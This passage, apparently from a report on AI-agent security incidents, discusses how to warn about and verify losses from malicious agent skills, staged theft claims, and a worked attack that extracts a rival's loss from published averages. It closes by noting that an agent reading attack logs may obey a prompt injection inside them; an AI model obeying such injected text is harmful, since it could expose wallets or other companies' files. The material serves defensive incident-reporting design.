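Requiring a confirmed theft before claiming a loss needn't delay warnings, because a warning needn't claim a loss. If warnings also had to wait for confirmation, more people could lose money in the meantime. Koi could tell people to remove 341 malicious skills without knowing whether any of them had stolen anything. SC Magazine's *CISA details known exploited vulnerabilities considerations* reports that CISA adds flaws to its catalog within 24 hours of receiving evidence of exploitation. It can act this quickly partly because attempted exploitation is enough for a listing.

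SecurityWeek reports that CISA can add a flaw it initially left out of its catalog if more evidence emerges. Outsiders can also nominate flaws through an online form. The deadlines for fixing flaws don't depend on proof of loss. According to ExecutiveGov, they depend on four factors, which are whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain.

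A careful warning may attract less attention than a frightening one, and fewer people will act on it. But repeated alarms about losses that nobody can find would probably do more harm, because operators would learn to ignore the next warning.

Many operators will never show outsiders their financial records, so a strict standard of evidence will leave out real losses. A report should therefore say that losses are unconfirmed, rather than that there were none. Operators might share more if someone they trusted checked their records privately and published only the type of incident and a range for the loss.

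Pustozerova and colleagues point to the EU's aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, require the removal of identifying details, and protect people from punishment for reporting. The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because airlines already have staff and procedures for reporting, while the owner of a hobby agent may not know that a reporting scheme exists.

Companies that sell security products gain from alarming counts, but they also found much of what the public knows about ClawHub and Moltbook. It is better to ask them for material that others can check than to ignore their evidence. If a company publishes its list of malicious skills and the criteria it used, another team can examine them, and the company's motive matters much less. A survey whose answers nobody can check deserves more suspicion.

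Writers should be equally cautious about companies that have a reason to make an incident look small. A developer may describe a break-in as a minor test failure, and a platform may say it has "no evidence" of misuse when it kept no records that could have shown any. Before repeating a claim of "no evidence", a writer should ask what the company checked.

**False claims.** Someone might invent a theft to claim a refund, such as the one Bankr promised, or to hide that they took the money themselves. An attacker might exaggerate how much they stole to impress other criminals. Proof that a claimant controls the emptied wallet isn't enough, because a thief who stole the key could also provide it. Records from before the theft are better evidence, such as a receipt from an exchange that sent money to the wallet months earlier.

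Staged thefts are harder to detect. An owner can move money to a second, secret wallet, show a real record of the transfer, and falsely deny having approved it. Investigators can watch for the money to reach an account linked to the owner, but it may never do so. When a claimant stands to receive a large refund, a writer should attribute the claim ("the owner says") until an independent party has examined it.

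A detailed report could reveal private messages or show other attackers which attacks worked. Kumar and colleagues limit this risk by publishing short excerpts without new attack text. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company should log from the smaller part it should disclose. They warn that an attacker might break into a company that has a duty to report, hoping the report will reveal its secrets.

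Publishing only totals doesn't always keep individual losses private. Suppose a registry publishes an average loss once five companies have reported. An attacker who knows that a rival is reporting files four false reports of $10,000 each. If the registry then publishes an average of $50,000, the five losses add up to $250,000, so the attacker can subtract the false $40,000 and learn that the rival lost $210,000. Checking who is reporting would make this attack harder, and publishing wide ranges would reveal less.

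Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing free text with broad categories, as VERIS does, so that each category contains enough reports to hide any one company. But if the categories are too broad, investigators can't tell a prompt injection from a stolen key, so they need more detail than the public does.

The people who receive the reports also have to protect their own systems. If they use an AI agent to read logs from an attack, those logs may contain the original prompt injection, and the agent may obey it. An agent that reads incident reports shouldn't have access to a wallet or to the other companies' files.
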